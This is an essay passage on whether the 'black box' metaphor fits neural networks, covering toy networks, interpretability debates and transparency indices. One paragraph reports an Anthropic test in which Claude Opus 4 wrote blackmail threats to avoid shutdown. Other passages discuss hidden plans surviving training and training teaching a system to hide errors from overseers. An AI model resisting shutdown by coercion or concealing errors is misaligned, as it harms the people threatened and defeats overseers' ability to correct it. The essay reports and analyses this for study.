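# The black-box metaphor for neural networks: what it assumes about hidden features and whether the critique holds

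## What a black box is and what a neural network shows

A black box is a system that an observer knows only by what goes into it and what comes out. The phrase comes from electrical engineering, and people now use it most often for artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern those steps, adjusting them until the network does well on a large set of examples. The builders can therefore measure how often the network is right and still not know why it gave a particular answer, which is what people usually mean when they call it a black box.

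Researchers disagree about how well the term "black box" fits neural networks. Anyone with access to a network's file can print every number in it, so in a plain sense nothing is hidden. Some critics also doubt that a network contains the meaningful parts that the metaphor leads people to expect. Much of the work on interpretability, the effort to explain what networks compute, is based on the assumption that such parts exist.

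### Inputs, outputs and nothing else

The term "black box" spread during the Second World War from the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where engineers housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases. It soon came to stand for a type of problem in which an engineer receives a sealed box with input and output terminals. He can apply any voltage to the input and read what he can at the output, and from this he has to work out as much as possible about the contents. Sometimes the box was literally sealed. When a secret bombsight went wrong, someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to return it for repair or scrap it.

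Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals that took shape in the 1940s, generalized the problem. A clinician testing the speech of a patient with brain damage faces a black box, and so does a psychologist running a rat through a maze. In every case, the data are a dated record of inputs and the corresponding outputs. An investigator can sort the record, find regularities in it and use them to make predictions, but has no other evidence.

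A record of a black box's inputs and outputs does not settle what is inside. One textbook compares a heavy wheel, which turns on a spring and drags through a trough of liquid, with an electrical circuit made of a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. If their values match, the same sequence of inputs produces the same sequence of outputs from both. If the middle of each device is covered, no test can tell them apart, however long it runs. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, similarly showed that indefinitely many arrangements of relays can produce any given behaviour.

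A perfect imitation of a black box can leave its inside unexplained. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described how to build such an imitation in his preface to the 1961 second edition of *Cybernetics* (1948). By a black box he meant an apparatus that performs a definite operation on its input, though we may know nothing of the structure that performs it. A white box was a similar apparatus built to a known plan to produce a chosen relation between input and output. His method feeds the same random noise into the black box and a set of white boxes, each of which computes one term of a mathematical series. Multiplying a white box's output by the black box's output and averaging the product over time gives that white box's weight. Together, the weighted white boxes do what the black box does. With suitable feedback they can set their own weights, which Wiener counted as a kind of learning.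 He added that the internal structure of the finished copy "may be vastly different" from that of the original.

The philosopher Mario Bunge (1963), in *A General Black Box Theory*, developed a mathematical theory of black boxes that covered physical, biological and social systems. He called the theory superficial because it left out the structure of the box. His definition, which *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) reprints in a footnote, begins by describing a black box as "a fiction" that stands for a set of concrete systems. On this view, whether something is a black box depends on how it is studied, so an engineer who fully understands a circuit may still treat it as one. The philosophers Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, mention a related distinction from the philosophy of cosmology between black boxes as opaque objects and black-boxing as a method,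 in which scientists deliberately ignore details irrelevant to their purpose.

### Two uses of the term in machine learning

Machine-learning writers have widened the term "black box". *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (Moreira, Chou and colleagues, 2020) defines a black-box predictor as a model whose internals the observer either does not know, or knows but cannot understand. An engineer of the 1940s would have used the term only for unknown internals. He would not have called a circuit a black box if he had its complete diagram, even if he found it hard to understand.

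Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if a company owns it and keeps it secret. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a black box in the second sense. Doboszewski and Elder note that, according to its documentation, the model is not especially complicated. Publishing it would therefore make it understandable, but a large neural network remains about as hard to understand after its owner publishes every weight.

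Many authors do not separate the two conditions. A widely used survey by Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, defines black boxes as systems that hide their internal logic from the user, which could describe a trade secret or a published network with a billion weights. Others explicitly use the wider sense. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) call any model a black box if a practitioner cannot easily interpret its operations by inspecting it, not just models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. They think this includes all but the very simplest neural networks, though they grant that we know both the networks' wiring and their learned numbers.

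*Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a paper on how to certify machine-learning products, argues that complex models should not be confused with black boxes, because a real black box would not permit any analysis of its internal states and neural networks do. This is correct for the engineering term, but it has not changed the wider usage, and restricting the term would not remove the difficulty that people use it to describe. A 2025 review, *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, starts from the usual definition of a black box, a thing whose inner mechanisms the observer does not know, but concedes that it is incomplete, because a model also looks opaque when so many of its elements matter that nobody can follow the steps in a reasonable time. Philosophers have developed several accounts of opacity in that sense.

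"White box" has changed meaning in the same way. Wiener used it for a device built according to a plan. Programmers usually mean a system whose inside they can read and change. Some definitions are stricter, and one cited in *Public Constitutional AI* requires both understandable features and a transparent process. The programmers' sense is the most useful for neural networks because it leaves open whether reading the inside of a system helps anyone understand it. Wiener's sense fits them badly because engineers plan a network's layout but not the numbers that make it work, which come from training.

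### Weights, activations and hidden units

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple rule. A common rule is

r(z) = max(0, z),

which replaces a negative total by zero and leaves any other total alone. The result goes on to units in the next layer, and the last layer gives the output.

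A neural network involves two kinds of numbers. The weights, a term that can include the constants, are set by training and stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the units compute in turning a particular input, such as a photograph, into an output, so they change with the input.

Each training example pairs an input with the correct output. The training procedure runs the network on an example, compares its output with the correct one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times. The examples give values for the input and output units but not for the units in between, so training can give those units whatever values help produce the correct output. Researchers call them hidden units because the examples don't include their values, not because the values are concealed. A line of code can print a hidden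 unit's activation as easily as the output.

### Two networks that pass the same tests

Two networks small enough to calculate by hand show what an observer gains by looking inside. Each has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units, h1 and h2, and one output, y.

Network A:
h1 = r(x1 + x2)
h2 = r(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2h2

Network B:
h1 = r(x1 − x2)
h2 = r(x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

Suppose that each input is either off (0) or on (1). There are then four possible inputs. Take the case where both are on. In network A the sum is 2, so h1 is 2; one less than the sum is 1, so h2 is 1; and the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. In network B both differences are 0, and so is the output. The other cases go the same way:

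| Input (x1, x2) | A: h1 | A: h2 | A: output | B: h1 | B: h2 | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output columns are identical. Both networks give 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so an observer who saw only the inputs and outputs would have no reason to think the networks were different. Training examples for this task would also contain only inputs and outputs. The word "hidden" refers to the values they leave out, shown in the four columns for h1 and h2, and the two networks compute these values differently. A adds the inputs and subtracts a penalty once the total exceeds 1. B compares the inputs in both directions and outputs the size of the mismatch.

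The formulas also let us predict outputs for inputs outside the four tests. Network A's output depends only on the sum of its inputs, so (0.5, 0.5) must give 1, as (1, 0) does. Network B's output depends only on the difference between its inputs, so (0.5, 0.5) must give 0, as (0, 0) does. Running the networks confirms both predictions.

A and B also differ away from the midpoint. For inputs between 0 and 1, A outputs the sum x1 + x2 when that sum is at most 1, and 2 minus the sum when it is greater. B always outputs the distance between x1 and x2. A's output minus B's is therefore twice the smaller input when the sum is at most 1, and twice the distance from the larger input to 1 when the sum is greater. If the possible inputs are drawn as a square with the four tests at its corners, this gap is twice the distance to the nearest edge. The networks agree only on the edges, so a tester who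 always set one input to exactly 0 or 1 would never find a difference, however many trials they ran.

An outsider could also have tried (0.5, 0.5), but had no reason to. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* argues more generally that to be sure how a real black box behaves, one would have to study every possible pair of input and output, because without knowledge of the inside one cannot even assume that the function changes smoothly between the tested points. Nobody can do that when inputs can take any value on a scale.

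Some internal differences do not affect the output. Doubling the weights into h1 in network A and halving the weight out of it gives h1 = r(2x1 + 2x2) and y = 0.5h1 − 2h2. Since r(2z) is always 2r(z), the activation of h1 doubles but the output stays the same for every input. As with the wheel and the circuit, different interiors produce the same behaviour. Someone who reads the weights can see the change but learns nothing from it about the network's behaviour.

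Readers can tell what the hidden units here compute from the formulas because each network has only eight weights, counting the constant in each hidden unit. Models with billions of weights have millions of units, and Davies and Khakzar observe that nobody could analyse every unit in detail. In a network of that size, a label such as "the sum of the inputs" is a hypothesis that researchers have to test by experiment.

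### The network that steered by the grass

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a robotics graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to drive. According to Scientific American's 2016 article *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, he drove a specially equipped Humvee for a few minutes at a time while the computer took in the view from a camera and his steering, and then he let the network steer. It went well until the Humvee came to a bridge and suddenly swerved to one side. Pomerleau avoided a crash by grabbing the wheel.

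He told the magazine that he had set out, as part of his thesis, to open the black box and learn "what it was thinking". He found the fault only after testing the software's responses to many different visual stimuli. The network had been using the grass along the sides of the road to determine the road's direction, and the bridge had no grass.

Pomerleau's network had the same problem as networks A and B, on a larger scale. On the roads where he trained it, a system that followed the road and one that followed the grass would have steered in much the same way, so nobody could have told them apart from a record of good driving there. The bridge revealed the difference, as (0.5, 0.5) does in the small example. Guidotti and colleagues report a similar case, in which a program seemed able to tell wolves from huskies but in fact called an animal a wolf when there was snow in the background. According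 to the article, Pomerleau got his answer by varying the inputs and watching the outputs, as engineers had always done with a box they could not open.

His remark about opening the box suggests three things, as the metaphor usually does: that a wall closes off the inside, that definite things lie behind it, and that we would understand them if we saw them.

The word "box" most directly suggests a wall. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes a black box as a closed entity whose workings cannot be scrutinized from outside. Pomerleau, however, had programmed his network himself and could have printed any weight in it, so his failure to recognize the grass in those numbers was not due to a lack of access.

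The phrase "what it was thinking" implies that there was some particular thing to find, a quantity in the network that stood for the edge of the grass. The engineering definition of a black box does not imply this, and Bunge's theory ignores the contents altogether. The idea that a box has separate items in it comes from ordinary boxes. The same Scientific American article gives a reason for caution: a network spreads what it has learned over the strengths of many connections and stores no single fact in one place. That alone does not show that the contents are indefinite. In network B, neither hidden unit holds the size of the mismatch between the inputs, but the sum of the two units equals it exactly. A quantity can therefore be spread over several units and still be definite, though only experiments can show whether trained networks contain such quantities.

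The metaphor also suggests that we would understand the contents of the box if we saw them. This suggestion is the easiest to overlook because it held in Pomerleau's case. Once he had the explanation, he could state it in a sentence, since "grass" is a word everyone knows. The article also contains a case where the suggestion might fail. Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, imagines a network trained on old mammograms, labeled by whether the women later developed breast cancer. Such a network might learn to predict the disease from signs in healthy-looking tissue that no doctor has ever described. A researcher who located the activations that carried those signs would still have no name for what she had found.

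## Who can see inside a network

Anyone who holds a neural network's file can read every number in it, and some researchers conclude that "black box" is the wrong name. Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argued this in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), which opposed a proposed moratorium on AI research. In her view, the real black boxes are brains, while neural networks are white boxes because we have "full read-write access to their internals". She wrote that a network is just a special type of computer program, which we can analyze and manipulate however we want "at essentially no cost". Later that year, she and Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, repeated the claim in *AI Is Easy to Control*.

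Belrose's comparison with brains is easy to accept. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Scanners pick up only coarse traces of their activity, such as blood flow, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the cells. Nobody has mapped all the connections or knows how strong each one is, so parents and teachers have to work from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments. Belrose thinks that if we could observe and modify everything in a brain, we could calculate which connections to adjust to get the behavior we wanted, as engineers routinely do with neural networks.

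### What access permits

Someone with full access to a network can record every activation as it runs, delete any part of it, calculate how each weight affects the error, and run it again from the same state.

Recording is the simplest of these. We use it to get the values of h1 and h2 in networks A and B, the two small networks that give the same output whenever each input is 0 or 1 but compute it differently.

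Deleting a unit means setting its activation to zero and letting the rest of the network run as before. In A and B, deleting h2 reveals the difference without a single new input:

| Input (x1, x2) | A: intact | A: without h2 | B: intact | B: without h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Without h2, network A gives the wrong output only when both inputs are on, because h2 supplied the penalty for that case. Network B gives the wrong output only when x2 is on and x1 is off, the one case h2 handled.

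The calculation that matters most to Belrose is the gradient. This is a list with one number for each weight, which gives the rate at which the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. Suppose that the weight from h2 to the output of network A, which should be −2, were −1. Call this weight w. For the input (1, 1), h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, so the output is 2 + w, which comes to 1 when it should be 0. If we measure the error by squaring the difference, it is

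E = (2 + w)²,

and its slope is 2(2 + w), which equals 2 when w is −1. The slope is positive, so lowering w reduces the error. Subtracting half the slope takes w from −1 to −2, and the output is then correct. Nobody needed to know that h2 acts as a penalty.

Real training adjusts all the weights together, in much smaller steps. Someone who could only change the weights and watch the output would need a separate run for each weight to estimate the gradient, which means billions of runs for a large network. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass, using the activations from a single run. Pope later told a critic that this advantage was the whole point of the white-box argument. The argument had almost nothing to do with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behavior by its internal computations, and it held even for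 engineers who had no idea how their network worked.

Experiments on a network are also easy to repeat. An experimenter can run an input, change one activation, run the same input again and attribute any difference in the output to that change. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, but the experimenter can fix the random numbers. Belrose and Pope count this repeatability as an advantage over psychology, whose subjects remember earlier trials.

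The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that the advantage depends on weights that stay fixed after training, as those of language models do. He expects powerful future systems to keep learning as they work, so a system in use would no longer be exactly the one that experimenters tested. Belrose replied that experimenters could roll the system back to a previous state, or include the learning in their experiments and see what the system does in different environments. Rolling it back recovers the tested system, but the results may still not apply to a copy that has been learning for a year.

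### What the gradient misses

Belrose goes further, saying that this step-by-step training, called gradient descent, is almost impossible to trick because all of an AI's thoughts are "transparent" to it. She argues that if a system were secretly planning to kill its user, training would almost surely make the plan less likely, since the plan would not help the system score well and gradient descent tends to favor the simplest solution that does.

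This goes further than the mathematics supports. The gradient measures only how each weight affects the error on the training examples. Networks A and B both have zero error on the four on-off inputs, so every slope is zero and further training on those inputs would change neither network. The procedure can use every weight and activation in both networks, but it does not remove the difference between them. Training also had access to every weight in Dean Pomerleau's driving network, yet the network learned to steer by the grass because that worked on the training roads. Belrose could answer that a murder plot is more complicated than a preference for grass, and so less likely to survive training. But that argument depends on which solutions training tends to produce, and access to the weights does not establish that.

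Sam Marks, an AI researcher who commented on Byrnes's post, agreed that white-box access is one of several advantages engineers have over anyone trying to shape a human, but he worried about what they would use it to optimize. If people reward outputs that look good to them, gradient descent will efficiently produce a system whose outputs look good, possibly by training it to hide errors from them.

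### Unlabeled parameters

A reader commenting on Belrose's essay compared a trained model to an undocumented program with a billion unlabeled parameters. Being able to look at such a program helps, the reader wrote, but doesn't make it a white box. Mechanistic interpretability researchers spend months on a single project, so the reader argued that "essentially no cost" could not be right. The reader compared the situation to walking past a dumpster that contains a suitcase full of money. In a sense you can pick it up for free, but you don't know it is there, and all the value is in knowing.

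Belrose answered that running a gradient-based optimizer on a network takes essentially no effort, and that she thought this was enough to make AI systems behave well. She described her own interpretability work as a bonus. She conceded that analyzing a network takes some effort, but said it takes far less than opening a skull.

The reader then asked Belrose to imagine handing a software engineer a one-terabyte compiled program, which a computer can run but people can barely read. The engineer can inspect every bit and step through the program as it runs. The reader predicted that most engineers would still call it closer to a black box. Belrose was willing to call it a white box in a minimal sense, but she thought networks were different because they have gradients. Making a compiled program do something new takes a lot of work, she said, but she could get a trillion network weights to do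 many things by training them a little further.

Being able to change a system is different from being able to understand it. A box with many knobs on the outside is still a black box, however much the knobs alter its behavior. An old thermostat with a broken dial can't be adjusted, but anyone can understand it after a brief explanation. A strip made of two metals bends as the room warms and flips a switch at a set temperature.

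I find the thermostat convincing against any attempt to define a white box by how easily we can reshape it.

Belrose is right that a network is a white box in the programmers' sense. She is wrong about how much effort analysis takes, unless "analyze" just means "calculate". Calculating a gradient is easy, but finding out what a hidden unit contributes to an answer can take a research team months.

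### Why "apple" and not "banana"

Byrnes had also argued with Belrose about these terms, and he was sick of it. He proposed that everyone stop using "black box" and "white box" and say what they meant in other words. In place of the terms, he offered two facts that he hoped all sides could accept.

Suppose that a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, reliably outputs "apple" after a certain prompt. Byrnes wrote that it might take him decades of work to give a satisfying intuitive explanation of why it didn't say "banana". Other engineered systems are usually easier to explain. If an airplane tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers can probably work out why fairly quickly. The people who maintain Linux, an operating system with a very large code base, can often explain odd behavior within minutes.

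Anyone who trains a language model can view all of its billions of weights and activations and adjust the weights by gradient descent. Nobody can do this to an animal, since even a mouse has too many neurons for anyone to measure and manipulate them all in real time.

Byrnes did not think either fact alone should make anyone optimistic or pessimistic about the dangers of AI. His "decades" is a guess, and some readers doubted it. Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI safety, expected researchers to have a fairly rigorous theory and set of tools for such questions in less than a decade, provided the design of language models did not keep changing. Another commenter suggested that the training data might be explanation enough, if it contained many passages that pushed the model towards "apple" and there was a logical story about where those passages came from.

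The proposal to drop the terms has not caught on. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) open *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* by calling deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, "famously a black-box learning method". A few pages later they write that nothing about the learning process is hidden.

They mean that a researcher can write down everything that goes into it. There is the architecture, which is the network's layout; the data; the task, which says how to score the network's outputs; and the learning rule, which says how to change the weights. In its simplest form the learning rule is

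new weights = old weights − step size × gradient.

Scientists studying many complex systems have to infer the governing equations from observations, but in deep learning people write the equations themselves. They can also record every weight, activation, gradient and error during training. Simon and colleagues conclude that the central obstacle to a theory of deep learning is complexity rather than opacity.

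They use "complexity" to mean that the parts of the system interact. Even in the small example, the slope for w depended on the value of h1, and therefore on the weights leading into h1. In a large network, each step of training changes billions of weights, and each change alters the effect of the others. The training data are also hard to summarize, since researchers can inspect every example and still have no simple description of what the examples have in common.

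Simon and colleagues use "opacity" to mean concealment. Other writers use it for any failure to understand how a system produces its results, and on that definition complexity is one of its causes. In *How the Machine "Thinks"*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three causes: companies and governments keep systems secret on purpose, most people lack the technical skill to read code, and machine-learning systems, at the scale that makes them useful, do not work in a way that matches human reasoning. Publication would end the secrecy, and education or a hired expert could make up for the lack of skill, but none of these would make a large network easy to follow. A researcher who has trained a large network herself faces only the mismatch with human reasoning.

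### The view from outside

Nothing in a network is hidden from someone who chose the architecture, collected the data and ran the training. Most people who use or study commercial AI systems did none of this. They reach the model through an API, an interface that takes in text over the internet and returns the model's reply. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that API access was the most common form of release among the models it tracked in 2025, and that few developers shared their training code. For API users, the model is a black box in the original engineering sense, because they can see its inputs and outputs but not its internals.

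In some ways outsiders are worse off than the wartime engineer with a sealed amplifier. His box stayed the same between tests, while a company can replace the model behind an API or run a quantized version, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The engineer also knew where his box began and ended. A chatbot's reply depends on the network, on a system prompt (standing instructions that the company adds to every conversation), and sometimes on filters that alter the text on its way in or out. An outsider who notices an odd reply may not know which of these produced it.

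The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large models that serve as the basis for many products. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), was published in December 2025 and scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Some indicators cover access to the model itself, such as whether the weights are open and whether outsiders have direct access to the training data. Others cover whether the company publishes its system prompt, a log of changes to the model, and its policy on legal action against outside evaluators who do good-faith research.

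The average score in 2025 was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, so the two averages are not directly comparable. But there are other signs that companies had become less open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, disclosed how much computation it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

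Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned no points in the category covering basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. Outsiders therefore could not have drawn a diagram of these networks' layers, even without the weights.

Outside evaluators sometimes get more access than the public, but this depends largely on the company. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let third parties assess a model before release, and that companies often published too little about their own tests for anyone to repeat them.

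Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model and to request access to it through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Act allows the Commission to fine the developers of such models from August 2026. The article does not mention weights by name, and source code without them would show a network's structure but not what it learned. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act relies mainly on documents that companies must publish, such as their safety frameworks.

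### Secrecy as a decision

In *The Black Box Myth* (2025), the writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio argues that companies benefit when people confuse interpretability with transparency. Interpretability, in his terms, is the unsolved scientific problem of how a network's connected numbers produce its text. Transparency means publishing the system prompt, the training data, the criteria for choosing that data and the rules for altering what users type or read. People made all of these choices and could disclose them now. He calls outsiders' ignorance of a model's rules "just a policy decision", not a black box.

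Salvaggio's best example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk had promised an AI that would seek the truth as far as possible and try to understand the universe. Salvaggio says Grok was distinctive at launch because of a line in its hidden system prompt, which told it to give "truthful and based insights" and to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Someone could learn why Grok sounded different from other chatbots by reading that line, which the company had written, without studying the model's activations.

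Salvaggio is less convincing about an experiment in which Anthropic asked its model Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model was given emails in which an engineer planned to shut it down. The emails also implied that the engineer was having an affair. The model wrote a blackmail threat in 84% of the runs. Salvaggio finds this unsurprising, because the prompt left only two options, blackmail or accepting the shutdown, and the model simply continued the story. That explains why blackmail came up, but not why it came up in 84% of the runs. The model had the same prompt in the runs where it made no threat, and a different model might have made threats far less often. Explaining the rate would require studying the model itself.

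Salvaggio also calls today's models "uneditable", but this doesn't contradict Belrose's point about read-write access, because the two are talking about different kinds of editing. An engineer can change any weight in a second, and can use training to push a model towards a desired behavior. Salvaggio means that engineers lack precise control over particular connections. That control would require knowing which of the billions of weights to change and what else would change with them.

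### What disclosure would settle

Publishing a model's weights would give outsiders the access that Belrose describes. If they could afford the computers to run the model, they could record its activations, delete units and check the company's claims about what happens inside it. They can already do this with open-weight models that are not far behind the best. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that on September 1, 2026, the four highest-scoring models on one widely used index were closed and the next four had open weights. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four and a half months, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete.

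Open weights reveal little about how a company made a model. DeepSeek and Alibaba release their weights but scored only 32 and 26, respectively, on the Transparency Index. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software.

A published system prompt would show outsiders whether a company had told its model to behave in a certain way, as in Grok's case, and when the company changed its instructions. It would not show how the network turns those instructions into a reply, or whether it follows them.

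With access to the training data, outsiders could answer questions that they can't answer from a model's weights or by prompting it. The most practical is whether the data included items from a test that the model later passed. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with its evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization. They could also see whose work a company had used and which groups or languages it had left out.

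Inspecting the training data alone is not enough to tell which patterns a network has learned. The camera images from Pomerleau's training drives showed both road and grass, so nobody could have told from them which one the network was using.

Researchers who have both the weights and the training data can try to trace an output to the training examples that most influenced it, as the commenter on "apple" and "banana" had in mind. Another participant in that discussion cited work in which Anthropic did this for questions about AI, using its own weights and data. Some of the influential examples came from science fiction and discussions of AI safety, but he cautioned that the work did not show that such texts were the main cause of power-seeking answers. Outsiders seldom have both the weights and the data. One exception, described by Mozilla, is a public consortium in Switzerland that trained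 a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

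## The argument that there may be no hidden features

Someone who has a network's weights still has to decide what to look for in them. The black-box metaphor suggests that the box contains definite items that each stand for something. Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, attacked this expectation in a 2023 blog post for Communications of the ACM. She was answering Matt Welsh, who had written in the same magazine that nobody really understands how large AI models work, and she asked what such an understanding would consist of.

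Hill's example is a network that has learned to recognize dogs in photographs. People who look inside it are puzzled because its nodes, or units, don't seem to match the features we would use to pick out a dog, such as a wet nose, ears and fur. Hill sees no reason why they should match. She compares the search to Twenty Questions, the guessing game that starts with "animal, vegetable or mineral?" Those categories help the players, but nobody thinks the universe is made of them. She finds it just as silly to expect a node for "wet nose".

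### Why a dog classifier needs no node for "wet nose"

Hill first argues that words cannot give a node its meaning. Even if the training data included the label "nose" and the network linked that label to a node, the link would only be to a piece of text and would carry no further meaning. Defining a node's meaning by its connections to other nodes adds no information either, because anyone who has the program already has those connections.

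She then turns to people, who can be good at recognizing things and bad at saying how they do it. We say that we know a dog by its nose, ears and fur, but we may go by its gait, the tilt of its head, the shape of its muzzle or the texture of its coat. If we don't use the features we list, we have little reason to expect them in a machine.

Hill's central question is why a nonhuman system would pick out human features at all. Western societies once explained personality by bodily fluids such as bile and phlegm, but she argues that everyone would be astonished to find units for those fluids in a modern network. A laboratory could also identify dogs by their DNA, which our senses can't detect. Hill concludes that the search for meaningful nodes is misguided. She writes that we know exactly how deep learning works, and that a network is a "number-crunching white box" that looks mysterious only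 when we try and fail to force its results into familiar concepts.

This argument shows that a network need not have a node for wet noses, but not that it lacks one or that looking for one is pointless. Researchers can find out by examining the network. There is also some reason to expect its features to overlap with human ones, because a dog classifier usually learns from photographs that people have sorted, and many of the dogs in them have visible noses. A unit that responded to noses would help to reproduce the sorting, though so might many units that respond to patterns we have no word for.

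Some of Hill's evidence counts against her argument. Image classifiers often rely on the background of a picture, and she takes this as a sign that they are detached from human concepts. But in the best-known examples, the networks relied on the snow behind the wolves and the grass beside Dean Pomerleau's road. These were the wrong things to use for the task, but people have words for them. Neither case shows that a unit inside the network stood for snow or grass, because the investigators found the fault by studying how the networks responded to images. Gait and muzzle shape are features too, so if a dog classifier turned out to use them instead of the wet nose, the search for features would have succeeded.

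Hill also considers only single nodes. In network B, only the sum of the hidden units gives the size of the mismatch, so someone who checked the units one at a time would miss it.

### Word vectors and human language

Hill treats word vectors differently from images. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a word, based on the words that tend to appear near it. The program word2vec became famous because its vectors allow a kind of arithmetic. Subtracting "male" from the vector for "king" and adding "female" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

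Two numbers per word are enough to show how this can happen. Let the first number be 1 for royalty and the second be 1 for the female sex:

king = (1, 0)
queen = (1, 1)
male = (0, 0)
female = (0, 1)

Then king − male + female = (1, 0) − (0, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), which is queen.

Real vectors often have hundreds of numbers, and usually no single one of them stands for royalty or sex. The arithmetic can work anyway. Replace each pair (a, b) by its sum and difference, (a + b, a − b):

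king = (1, 1)
queen = (2, 0)
male = (0, 0)
female = (1, −1)

Neither number now stands for royalty or sex alone, but king − male + female is (2, 0), which is still queen.

Hill finds the result intriguing but doesn't see how it could be otherwise. She says the data come directly or indirectly from dictionary definitions, so the output naturally reflects structures already in the data. Word2vec learns from ordinary text instead, but her point still holds because people wrote that text.

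If she is right about word vectors, her argument about the dog classifier applies much less to language models. Unlike the light reflected from a dog, most of a language model's training text is shaped by human concepts, because people used those concepts to write it. Keeping track of a queen's sex and rank helps a model predict the next word in a story about her, because the writer kept track of them too. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) similarly says that language models use natural language and arguably inherit its meanings. He finds it tricky to say whether a model trained only to predict words represents mainly words or also the world, but thinks it can capture at least some of the world's structure.

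Language models learn from text that people wrote, which is a reason to look for human concepts in them but doesn't guarantee that we will find them. Networks A and B gave the same outputs on four inputs by computing different quantities, and a language model might likewise write correctly about queens without computing sex and rank separately. Hill calls our semantics parochial, so she would add that if we found "queen" in such a model, we would learn about our language and not about nature. Someone who wants to know why the model wrote a certain sentence can accept that, because their question is about the model.

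### Criteria A, B and C

In *Black Boxes, Beetles and Beasts*, the philosopher Ian Ground (2025) starts from the explanations people ask for. Suppose a bank's computer refuses someone a credit card. She asks why, and the bank answers that she or her circumstances met criteria A, B and C.

This answer is true for a traditional program, whose rules a programmer wrote. The program might refuse anyone who has missed more than two payments. One of its variables then represents a fact about the applicant, the number of payments she has missed. She could follow the same steps herself and reach the same refusal. Ground calls such systems "domain homogeneous" and says their results are rationally recoverable.

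Ground contrasts them with convolutional neural networks, a type common in image recognition, when these are used to classify inputs rather than generate new material. For these networks, he says, the answer "criteria A, B and C" is false. The bank could describe the weights and the training procedure, but the applicant wanted a reason that concerned her. Ground thinks that for some senses of "why", the nature of the system makes such a reason impossible to find.

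The beetle in his title refers to a thought experiment by Ludwig Wittgenstein. Everyone has a box containing what they call a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's box. Wittgenstein pointed out that people could go on using the word even if the boxes held different things, or nothing. Ground suggests that philosophers in Wittgenstein's tradition should be "intensely relaxed" about opaque AI systems. That may not reassure the applicant, who can't correct a mistake if nobody can tell her what counted against her.

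Being able to follow the steps does not distinguish the two kinds of system, because a person with enough time could also do a large network's arithmetic by hand, as we did for networks A and B. That person would know every number but might have no idea what the ones in the middle stood for. Ground's claim therefore requires that no quantity in the network stands for a fact about the applicant, which is hard to establish. The answer "criteria A, B and C" could be false because there were no criteria, but it would also be false if there were four thousand, each a small fact about the applicant's finances. A network that applied four thousand criteria would be full of hidden features, even if a list of them would be of little use to the applicant.

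### What labels are worth

Ground's contrast assumes that the variables in a traditional program stand for what their labels suggest. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that these labels make the programs look clearer than they are.

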